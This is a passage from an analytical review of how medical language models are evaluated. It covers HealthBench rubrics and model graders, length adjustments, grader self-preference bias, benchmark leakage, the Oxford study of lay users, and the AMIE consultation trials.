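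Physicians agreed with the grader about as often as they agreed with one another, 55% to 75% of the time in both cases. *MeditronFO* (2026) repeated the check with the open model Gemma 4 31B as the grader. Gemma scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for physicians measured against their colleagues.

A model grader is thus about as reliable as one more physician, but that is a modest standard because physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They disagreed most about whether a reply sought enough context (30.0%) and handled emergency referrals properly (25.8%), both of which are central to a consultation. Differences in leniency between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement slightly,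 although these problems explain only about 3% of the variation.

All these judgements concern 34 "consensus" criteria that recur across conversations, so they provide little evidence about the thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on those in *JHealthBench-L*. They adapted 79 patient conversations and their full rubrics for Japan, and had two physicians independently apply 911 of the criteria to a model's replies. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of them.

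Graders that do similarly well on the consensus criteria can still give different benchmark scores. Gemma's macro F1 was close to GPT-4.1's, but *MeditronFO* found Gemma more lenient on the case-specific criteria and stricter on the consensus ones. When Inspect Evals used GPT-4o mini as the grader on 250 difficult conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205, compared with 0.02 in OpenAI's paper. The smaller sample may explain part of that difference, but scores from different graders still aren't comparable enough to rank together.

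### Scores then and now

OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-4o scored 32.0% on HealthBench and o3 scored 59.8%. On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, they scored 0.0% and 31.6%. Both models are long out of date, but the developer of a medical model tested newer ones for the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41.2% on the Hard set and Claude Opus 5 scored 32.0%. These scores are adjusted for length and the 2025 scores are not, so comparing them shows only roughly how much models have improved.

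Because an average can hide an occasional terrible reply, OpenAI also measured the worst of several replies to the same conversation. If a model's five replies score 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 but the worst is 0.1. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance was a third lower, which would take a model from 0.60 to about 0.40. Some of that drop may come from the grader, because taking the lowest score picks out replies that the grader happened to mark harshly. When Hisada and colleagues graded the same replies twice against identical criteria, 7.3% of the verdicts changed.

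OpenAI also had physicians write replies. Their replies scored 0.13 without AI and 0.48 when they could start from the answers of April 2025 models, which scored 0.49 by themselves. The replies written without AI missed many of the listed points, but OpenAI acknowledges that doctors don't normally answer patients in long chat messages, so the 0.13 is very weak evidence of how the physicians would have done in person.

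### HealthBench Professional

HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026, uses conversations with clinicians instead of patients. It covers questions about care, medical writing and research. About a third of the examples come from doctors who were trying to find the models' weaknesses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The physicians who were compared with the model had unlimited time and internet access.

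The September figures below come from Vellum, a software company that compiled the results published with GPT-6 Astra.

| Source of the replies | Reported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | April 2026 | 43.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | April 2026 | 59.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 60.5 |
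| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 60.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 63.4 |

OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench values on September 22 because of a misconfiguration, according to the change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The launch score of 63.4 may therefore no longer be correct.

Doctors picked many of the examples to make models fail, which probably puts the models at a disadvantage and makes their lead over physicians more impressive. But the comparison still rewards thorough written answers, and a clinician who asks a colleague for advice may prefer a two-sentence reply.

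### Rubrics for a whole consultation: MedDialogRubrics

*MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies rubrics to an interactive benchmark with 5,200 fictional patients and over 60,000 criteria, or about 12 per patient. The criteria list what a competent doctor would ask.

Language models drafted these criteria from clinical guidelines. Other language models scored the drafts, checked that they covered the warning signs of serious disease, and sent weak ones back for revision. Three medical experts then voted on each criterion, and the team kept those with at least two votes.

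The patient simulator answers from a list of single facts. If a reply contradicts the list, the software blocks it and prompts the simulator to correct it. This check and stricter instructions together reduced the rate of made-up statements from 12.9% to 4.9%. But when the list has no answer, the simulator gives a plausible one, which can add a misleading clinical fact.

The doctor model has up to 12 turns and can stop earlier. Its score is the total weight of the criteria it satisfies divided by the total weight of all the criteria. The team tested four models, all from 2025:

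- Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a peak of about 52% after 9 or 10 turns.
- GPT-5 was below 30% after four turns but kept improving, and overtook DeepSeek-R1 by the ninth.
- DeepSeek-R1 levelled off near 40%.
- Qwen3-235B hardly got past 30–35%, however long it continued.

It isn't clear what these percentages measure. Gong and colleagues describe them as precision, the share of the model's questions that match the list, but also conclude from them that even the best model missed nearly half of the criteria. That conclusion treats 52% as coverage, the share of the criteria that the model's questions matched. A model that asked only two questions, both on the list, would have perfect precision but very poor coverage.

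The team compared the graders' verdicts with experts' on 300 cases. A majority vote of three models had an F1 of 75–79%. Two of the three, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also being tested, and the third was related to DeepSeek-R1.

### Rewards for length

A longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested the effect of length on another medical benchmark that uses rubrics. Two models gave concise, normal and detailed answers to 406 cases. The detailed answers were three to four times as long as the concise ones, and both models' scores rose with length.

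The extra points may have been deserved, because a request for detail also changes what an answer contains. Someone starting insulin may need the extra paragraph on low blood sugar. But a frightened patient may not read that far, and the advice earns the same credit under a rubric wherever it appears.

HealthBench Professional adjusts for this:

adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000), with c = 0.0000294.

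A reply of 5,000 characters loses about 0.09, or 9 points out of 100. KMed-31B's developer applied a similar adjustment to HealthBench Hard, with a larger c of 0.0000784. KMed's answers averaged about 4,100 characters, so its score fell by about 16 points, from roughly 42% to 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1,700 characters and gained about 2 points. The adjustment moved KMed from ahead of both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to behind both. The ranking thus depends on the size of the length penalty, which no medical fact determines.

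Developers can also adapt to the length penalty. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system, reports that the system's answers scored worst on HealthBench Professional when they were shorter than 2,000 characters, and that the penalty outweighed the extra credit beyond 5,000. The developers then instructed the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, which reduces the penalty by about 4.7 points. They chose the target by looking at the score, though shorter answers may well be better for readers.

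### Local practice and individual judgement

Hisada and colleagues show that a translated rubric can penalize correct advice if it isn't adapted to the new country. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly advised someone with acute chest pain to call 119, the Japanese ambulance number. The reply scored 0.51 under a direct translation of the original rubric, which came from a Brazilian conversation. The criteria required Brazilian emergency numbers and penalized the reply for not recommending aspirin. The same reply scored 0.84 under the version adapted for Japan. Across 18 models, none of 54 replies met the translated criterion about calling an ambulance, while 48 met the adapted one.

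The original criterion was presumably right for a Brazilian patient, so this is an argument against translating HealthBench without adapting it. The 18 models stayed in much the same order, and the average score rose by only 0.027. A translated rubric may therefore be good enough for choosing between models but too unreliable for judging whether a particular answer is safe in Japan.

Faults in the original rubrics accounted for over a third of the problems the team corrected. One rubric gave 7 points for advice to stop a medicine and deducted 10 for the same advice, apparently because several physicians had contributed without reconciling their views. A reply with that advice would lose 3 points overall, although one of the physicians considered it right. Another rubric deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions.

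*GAPS* (2025) objects more broadly that HealthBench's physicians chose the criteria and weights without a stated link to guidelines or evidence, so nobody can check why one criterion is worth 7 points and another 3. *GAPS* generates its criteria from guidelines, as Gong and colleagues do. That makes the reasons easier to trace, but guidelines often include little on how to calm a frightened patient or what to ask first, where a physician's judgement may be the best evidence available.

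### Graders and developers that mark their own work

A model grader may give higher marks to answers that resemble its own. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models grade one another on HealthBench. After adjusting for each grader's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 overrated its own answers by over 4 points out of 100 and the small model Gemma 3 4B by nearly 11. The two Llama models did not strongly favor their own answers. The reference was a majority vote of five models, so the study measures how far a grader departs from other models rather than from physicians.

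Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found the same tendency in newer models. Eight models answered 620 questions from doctors and then ranked all the answers without being told which model had written each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 positions on average. In simulated consultations the difference was about half as large.

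These results don't show that HealthBench's official grader, GPT-4.1, favours OpenAI's models. Pombal and colleagues didn't test it as a grader, and GPT-5 slightly underrated gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model. On a separate test of following instructions, they found that a panel of graders from several companies reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The bias matters most for close rankings. A 4-point advantage could reverse GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5 on HealthBench Professional, but it couldn't explain the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

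OpenAI wrote the benchmark, supplied the grader and published scores for its own products, so it had many opportunities to make choices that favoured them. Its best defence is that the data are public and others can run the test. KMed-31B's developer measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 59.1 on HealthBench Professional, close to the 60.5 reported at launch. Hisada and colleagues, who used a Qwen model as the grader, got a result less favourable to OpenAI. On their Japanese version, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.627, Claude Opus 5.5 0.613 and GPT-6.1 Sol 0.574. That ranking is based on only 79 conversations and is not adjusted for length.

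OpenAI also used human graders for *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). A panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 replies, comparing those from models with those written by other physicians. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies higher than the physicians' on every criterion and found that they missed fewer warning signs and failed less often to ask for necessary context. Using human graders avoids having a model grade replies from related models, but OpenAI still chose the conversations and the criteria, and it doesn't say in the announcement whether the panel knew which replies came from a model.

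## Whether benchmark scores predict results with human users

A benchmark score describes how a model did on a test. To conclude from a high score that members of the public can safely use the model, one has to assume at least five things:

1. The test cases resemble the ones people will bring.
2. The model has not seen the cases before.
3. The simulated user behaves like a person.
4. The grader rewards what matters to the patient.
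5. People act on the advice.

If any of these assumptions is false, a high score may be a poor predictor of results with human users. For example, a model could give faultless advice to every simulated patient but help no real patients because they ignore it. The assumptions about the simulated user and the grader look doubtful, since simulated patients tend to be more forthcoming than real ones and a model grader is only about as reliable as one more physician.

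### The choice of cases

Chen and colleagues judged 37 of the 56 medical benchmarks they reviewed to be insufficiently diverse or representative. Some consultation benchmarks have the same weakness. For example, DDXPlus covers only one group of complaints, and Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis benchmark uses difficult published cases.

The mix of cases can change which model scores highest. In this invented example, half the benchmark cases involve common diseases and half involve rare ones, but only 5% of clinic patients have a rare disease.

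| Model | Accuracy on common diseases | Accuracy on rare diseases | Benchmark score | Accuracy in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 93.3% |
| B | 85% | 80% | 82.5% | 84.8% |

Model B scores higher on the benchmark, but model A makes less than half as many mistakes in the clinic. Model A still may not be safer, because a disproportionate share of its mistakes involve rare diseases, some of which may be deadly.

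### Leaked cases and LiveClin

A benchmark's cases may be in a model's training data, a problem researchers call leakage or contamination. Turning an exam question into a conversation, as MediQ and AgentClinic do with cases from MedQA, doesn't remove this risk. A model that recognizes a case from its opening facts can answer without getting more information from the patient.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LiveClin*, address leakage by using cases too recent for most models to have seen. They turned each of 1,407 case reports, published in medical journals in the first half of 2025, into a series of three to six multiple-choice questions. The questions follow the patient from the first visit to long-term care and include scans and other images. OpenAI's o3 wrote the questions, and 239 physicians checked them. The model's answers don't change the facts it sees next, so LiveClin is a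 static benchmark despite its many steps.

The best of 26 models got 35.7% of the cases right. This score understates how well it did on individual questions because, as in TeleMedBench, one failure fails the whole case. With an average of 4.69 questions per case, a model that got each one right 80% of the time would complete only about 35% of the cases. The researchers also tested physicians on 100 of the cases. GPT-5 and o3 scored slightly above the attending physicians and below the more senior chief physicians, though o3 may have had an advantage because it also wrote and pre-screened the questions. All 26 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are out of date.

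In a pilot study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 got up to 45.0% of cases right when they dated from before its training data ended, and nearly 10 points fewer when they were newer. Other models showed the same pattern. If the whole drop came from leakage, meaning that the model had seen the older cases in training, memory would account for about a fifth of GPT-5's score on those cases. But medicine also changes, and a model can't know about a treatment that came out after its training. The researchers attribute the drop to both causes, and the pilot doesn't separate them. Leakage means that the older score was too high from the start, while outdated knowledge means that the model's advice to patients gets worse with time.

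The team plans to replace all the cases every January and July, at an estimated $53,500 per update, most of it for the physicians' checks. Replacing the cases protects well against leakage but doesn't make them typical, because journals publish case reports about patients who are unusual in some way. To find out how much this matters, clinicians marked each case as rare or common. Most models' accuracy differed by less than five points between the two groups, and GPT-5 and o3 did better on the rare cases. This is reassuring about rare diseases, but a patient with a common disease whose case is published probably has an odd form of it, so even the "common" group may contain few ordinary patients.

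### The Oxford study

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford measured what members of the public decided after using a language model. They recruited 1,298 UK adults online between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers) or a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site.

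Participants worked through up to two of ten written scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. In one, the participant is a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario also describes the person's lifestyle and medical history, including irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what to mention.

They then chose a disposition from five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best disposition for each. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it included any condition on their combined list, with no penalty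 for wrong guesses.

This design avoids most problems with cases and leakage. The scenarios cover conditions that people face at home, from colds and hay fever to gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. The doctors wrote them for the study, so the models can't have memorized them. Given the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%, compared with 20% for guessing.

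People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did significantly better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one, but those odds still put its success rate at no more than about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right disposition. Overall, 43.0% of these choices were right, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

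On their website, Bean and colleagues summarize this by saying that people are "better off" with online searches or their own judgment. That is true for naming the condition but overstated for choosing where to seek care, which probably matters more for safety.

### Where the right answer was lost

The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which lets readers trace each model's results from the written scenario to the user's decision. All figures are percentages of cases with at least one relevant condition.

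| Model | Alone, with the full scenario | Mentioned by the model in conversation | In the user's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | under 34.5 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | under 34.5 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | under 34.5 |

In about 29 of every 100 GPT-4o cases, the user's answer missed the condition because GPT-4o never mentioned it, although GPT-4o could have named it from the full scenario. In at least 31 more, GPT-4o mentioned the condition but the user's answer left it out.

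The second loss is more surprising, because the user had a right answer on the screen, though usually with wrong answers beside it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Users' final answers named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so users did only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. Naming fewer conditions also meant dropping some correct ones. Someone who keeps 1.33 out of 2.21 suggestions at random keeps about 60% of the right ones, which alone would take GPT-4o from 65.7% to roughly 40%. Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, an article by a member of the Oxford team, adds that people did not always notice or remember the diagnosis the chatbot had mentioned.

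The scoring probably exaggerates the total loss a little, because a model that answers directly can list many conditions without penalty, while most people list only one or two.

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what went wrong in the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. In seven of these 16, users gave more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

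The models made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, a model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones when the user gave more details. In two others, the model focused on a single unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Some users handled errors well, and one guided Llama 3 back to the right answer after it misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone.

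The researchers describe one pair of conversations as an extreme case of inconsistency. Two people given the brain-bleed scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important sign of this kind of bleeding, so the difference was not arbitrary. But GPT-4o failed to ask the first person how the headache had started, and the symptoms that person did report were alarming enough to justify urgent care.

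Adam Mahdi, a senior member of the team, said in the Science News article *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. This describes the result fairly, but it makes the problem sound like the users' fault. A doctor is expected to ask for what a patient leaves out, and much of the first loss comes from the model's failure to ask, which MediQ measures. Thirty transcripts are too few to show how common each kind of failure is.

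### Two attempts to predict the human results

Bean and colleagues then checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results.

For the first check, they collected 236 MedQA questions that mention the conditions in their scenarios. For each scenario, they compared each model's accuracy on the related questions with the accuracy of people who used that model. The MedQA score was higher in all 30 comparisons for conditions and in 26 of 30 for dispositions. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated.

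The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the size of the gap. Some scenarios had few matching questions (six for tinnitus), so one answer could change the MedQA score by 17 points. Also, a question that mentions gallstones may ask about surgery rather than what someone with stomach pain should do next.

The second check replaced the participants with GPT-4o as a patient simulator. It received a scenario, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. The study ran each of the 30 combinations of scenario and model ten times, for 300 conversations. The simulated users did better than people, with 60.7% correct on conditions and 57.3% on dispositions. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated users chose the right disposition or none did.

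To test prediction, the researchers fitted a straight line for each model across the ten scenarios:

human accuracy = a + b × simulated accuracy.

If b is 1, people score 10 points higher on a scenario where simulated users score 10 points higher. If b is 0, simulated users' scores do not help predict people's scores.

| Model | b for dispositions | b for conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
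| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The margins of error are wide because each line is based on only ten points, and each point is based on about 60 human answers. Even so, every range in the table is well below 1, so gains in simulation did not fully carry over to people.

The simulation showed no sign of predicting human results for conditions. The disposition results are a bit better than they look. Simulated accuracy was nearly always 0% or 100%, while averages over many people are rarely so extreme, and this alone makes b small. If people scored 30% on every scenario where the simulated users all failed and 60% on every scenario where they all succeeded, b would be only 0.3, even though the simulation would have separated the hard scenarios from the easy ones perfectly. For GPT-4o, the simulation may therefore have been somewhat useful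 for finding the scenarios that people would get wrong, even though it badly overstated how often people would be right.

Both checks compare scenarios within one model. Hospitals and regulators more often want to compare models, but three models are too few to check whether benchmark scores help with that. The limited evidence isn't encouraging. GPT-4o chose the right disposition 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3 when both worked alone, but neither the people using GPT-4o nor those using Llama 3 differed significantly from the control group.

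### How far the results extend

The most common objection to this study is that its models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues accept that newer ones are likely to score higher on medical benchmarks. But more medical knowledge would not have helped much with naming conditions, because the models alone already did that in 94.9% of cases. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini now answers 97.4% of licensing questions correctly, but that improvement would do little for a user who forgets to mention where the pain is. To close the gap between how models perform alone and with users, newer models would have to ask better questions and give clearer recommendations, and they may well do both. In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-5.5 Instant failed to ask for necessary context less often than physicians did in their written responses.

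Better medical judgement has more room to improve dispositions, the choice of what level of care a patient needs. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on other written cases with no human users. The models chose the right level of care 63.6% of the time when they had to answer with one of four letters and couldn't ask questions first, and 70.1% of the time with a natural format. GPT-5.3 Instant, which the researchers added later, scored 72.9% with the first format and 81.5% with the second. The cases differ from Oxford's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a test that forbids questions evidently understates what models can do.

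Another limit is that the participants weren't ill. They were paid £2.25 to imagine having symptoms described on a page of text. A person with real chest pain would be more frightened and perhaps more careful. They could also answer questions that the text doesn't cover, such as whether the pain gets worse when they press on the spot. But fear could make them worse at describing symptoms or weighing advice, and it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

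The control group was also a demanding comparison, because the NHS website is free, written for the public and organized around the same services as the five answer options. People in a country without such a site might gain more from a chatbot. Search engines made limited use of AI summaries at the time of the study, but a control group searching the web today would probably read some AI advice too.

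The study was mostly well run. The team registered its plan for the human experiment in advance, and the 101 people who dropped out after assignment were spread evenly across the groups. The team added the tests of models alone afterwards to help explain the human results.

### Later studies with users

No published trial seems to have repeated the Oxford design with a leading model of late 2026. The closest studies compare or measure different things.

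In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (2025), Kopka, Wang and colleagues had people choose a level of care before and after using a tool. Their accuracy hardly changed with a language model (54.8% before, 54.2% after), but rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with a good symptom-assessment app. The language-model result agrees with Oxford's, while the app's result shows that software can improve laypeople's decisions. Such apps usually lead the user through set questions and end with one recommendation, which would address both losses in the Oxford conversations.

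A trial in Lahore is testing that idea directly. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* lists it as recruiting since July 2026, with 220 planned participants and results due in 2027 at the earliest. All participants use GPT-4o, but in one of the two arms it is instructed to ask about the patient's history first and then list the possible conditions, how likely each one is and where to seek care. If that version does better, the Oxford result was at least partly due to how the chatbots conducted the conversation. However, GPT-4o will be about three years old when the results come out.

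The most favourable recent result comes from *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a study offered to 5,960 US adults through Google's health app. It compared a plain chatbot with two versions of an agent that takes people through set steps to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient's situation than the chatbot's, and about as safe. Users of the agents more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. This is compatible with the Oxford study, because all the groups used AI and nobody measured whether people reached the right diagnosis or disposition. Feeling prepared is also weak evidence of a good decision. In the Oxford study, GPT-4o users were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes,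 although they had done worse at naming conditions.

*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes a much larger trial in which 6,360 people each judged one of 48 vignettes, first alone and then with either DeepSeek or a search engine. With nearly five times as many cases as Oxford used, it could provide more evidence about accuracy and show much more reliably which cases go wrong. Another copy of the registration gives July 2025 as the completion date, but no results appear to be public yet. The trial excluded people who finished in under six minutes in the DeepSeek group, but only those who finished in under three minutes in the search group. This could remove more careless users from the DeepSeek group and make its results look better.

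*Directional AI Advice* (2026) offers some evidence on whether people act on what a chatbot tells them. Patients randomly given access to a chatbot before seeing a physician asked for different things and reported less intention to follow the physician's advice. People can evidently take a chatbot's advice seriously, but this benefits them only if the advice is better than the physician's.

### Better benchmarks or assumptions that no benchmark can test

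There are two main explanations of why benchmark scores don't carry over to users, and they lead to different remedies.

Chen and colleagues blame the way developers build benchmarks. Their checklist, MedCheck, has 46 criteria covering everything from a benchmark's purpose to its upkeep. A language model scored 56 benchmarks from 0 to 2 on each criterion, and three researchers in language processing then corrected the scores. Half of the benchmarks followed no formal medical standard, such as the international classification of diseases. Twenty-five did not include safety and fairness in their design, 31 had no clear audit or expert review of their data, and 19 measured only one thing, such as accuracy. Chen and colleagues think developers start from convenient material like exam questions and consider clinical use afterwards. They recommend representative data, tests with noisy input, and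 protection against leakage into training data, for example with a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets model developers find the benchmark's files and leave them out of training.

These are sensible recommendations, but the Oxford study suggests that they aren't enough. Its scenarios were new, covered common problems, and had answers from seven experienced doctors. A benchmark made from them would do well on many of the MedCheck criteria, but its score of 94.9% would still have predicted users' results very poorly.

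Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, start from this gap. They divide the assumptions behind a benchmark into two kinds:

- Task assumptions concern the conversation, for example whether patients write as doctors do. Researchers can test them by comparing the benchmark's prompts and replies with a sample from real use.
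- Outcome assumptions concern what happens because of the conversation, for example whether the user follows the advice. Testing them requires data on people's decisions or health.

If R_B is a model's performance on the benchmark and R_D its performance in use, then approximately

R_D − R_B = the sum of Γₐ over all assumptions a,

where Γₐ is the change that comes from dropping assumption a. Raman and colleagues applied this to the Oxford data by dropping one assumption at a time:

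| Version | Relevant condition named | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's full scenario in one message | 95% | |
| Participant's own words in one message | 83% | 12 |
| Participant's own words in a conversation | 64% | 19 |
| Participant's final answer | 34% | 30 |

Raman and colleagues attribute the first 31 points to task assumptions, which a better benchmark could remove, and the last 30 to outcome assumptions, which it couldn't. The even split is approximate. They say that it comes from a single study and that the shares can depend on the order of the steps. The split also depends on the measure used. By Bean and colleagues' own count, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, which would make the split roughly 26 to 34.

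Benchmarks can measure part of what causes the loss of the last 30 points, because the size of that loss depends partly on the model. If the model offers two or three conditions, most of them wrong, the user has to choose among them without medical training. The loss would probably be smaller if the model gave one clear and correct recommendation, and a benchmark can measure how clear a reply is without involving users. But researchers have to observe people at least once to learn how much clarity helps and whether people who understand the advice follow it.

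Raman and colleagues propose that developers publish a BenchmarkCard, a short form that states who wrote the cases, whether the cases contain all the information, whether they involve conversation, and who makes the final decision. A hospital could then mark which of these conditions hold for its own patients. The researchers also propose testing in stages, from the benchmark to samples of real conversations and finally to experiments with users. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the cards improve decisions.

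They answer the objection about cost by saying that a few samples from real use are enough to test task assumptions. A few samples are enough only when the effect is large. Reliably detecting a fall from 95% to 83% takes around 100 cases per version, but detecting a fall from 95% to 93% takes over 2,000, and those two extra errors per hundred people could be serious if they are missed heart attacks.

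Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. The Oxford team finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time newer models had replaced all three it tested. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Mahdi compares the testing he wants with clinical trials for new medicines, but a medicine stays the same after its trial. A cheap test that predicted human results would help, because developers could rerun it for every new model. GPT-4o with a short instruction to act as a patient failed to predict those results, but a simulator built from records of how people really describe symptoms and choose among suggestions might do better. Bean and colleagues have made the conversations from their study public, so researchers can check a new simulator against them before relying on it.

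## Trials with patient actors and clinic patients

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a language-model system designed to hold medical consultations. Its developers have tested it on patient simulators, patient actors and people with real appointments, so we can check whether good results hold up as the patients become more realistic. The comparison is imperfect because AMIE's underlying model changed between studies.

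### Text chat with patient actors

*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors. Patient actors played 159 scenarios from Canada, the United Kingdom and India in a format like an OSCE. For each scenario, the actor consulted both AMIE and a doctor by text chat, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialist physicians then rated the consultations.

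AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. AMIE was about as accurate when it diagnosed from the doctors' conversations as from its own, so its advantage seems to have come from interpreting the facts better rather than from asking better questions. The specialists rated AMIE higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors did so on 25 of 26. These measures overlap, since a rater impressed by a long, careful reply will probably give it credit for empathy, explanation and thoroughness.

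The main objection is that doctors rarely consult by typing, so text chat puts them at a disadvantage to a language model. A doctor who types slowly will ask fewer questions and write shorter, colder replies, which a rater can easily mistake for poor skill.

### Video consultations

In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed this handicap by letting the doctors see and hear the patient. Fifteen professional actors played 100 scenarios, each with AMIE by video, AMIE by text and one of ten doctors by video. The video version of AMIE runs three parts at once. One talks to the patient, another plans what to ask and keeps track of the possible diagnoses, and a third watches and listens for signs such as a cough. Twenty other primary care doctors marked the consultations against a 20-point rubric for each scenario.

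A pilot study with 20 other scenarios tested the objection about typing more directly. In it, both AMIE and the doctors consulted by text, by voice alone and by video. A model grader, Gemini 3.0 Flash, awarded these percentages of the rubric points:

| Area | AMIE, text | AMIE, voice | AMIE, video | Doctors, text | Doctors, voice | Doctors, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 78.3 | 78.3 | 81.7 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 72.5 |
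| Perception and examination | 42.5 | 52.1 | 70.4 | 26.2 | 37.9 | 55.0 |
| Whole rubric | 72.4 | 73.7 | 79.7 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 68.9 |

Switching from text to voice raised the doctors' overall score by 11 points and AMIE's by only 1. In history-taking, AMIE's lead shrank from 21 points to less than 1. Text chat evidently handicaps doctors, and typing probably explains a good part of AMIE's advantage in the first trial. AMIE still led overall by 7 points with voice and 11 with video. But each version had only 20 consultations, so the margins of error are about 5 to 10 points either way, and the grader belongs to the same family of models as AMIE.

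In the main study, human evaluators also scored AMIE higher. The table compares their scores for the video consultations with the model grader's scores from the pilot.

| Area | AMIE, human marks | Doctors, human marks | AMIE, pilot | Doctors, pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 86 | 78 | 81.7 | 72.5 |
| Perception and examination | 74 | 47 | 70.4 | 55.0 |
| Reasoning and diagnosis | 90 | 76 | 97.5 | 76.2 |
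| Treatment plan | 79 | 67 | 62.5 | 67.5 |
| Communication | 85 | 68 | 90.0 | 72.5 |
| Whole rubric | 83 | 68 | 79.7 | 68.9 |

AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 91% of the scenarios and the doctors' in 77%. The correct diagnosis was among AMIE's top three in 98% of the scenarios and among the doctors' in 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Consultations lasted about nine minutes with both AMIE and the doctors.

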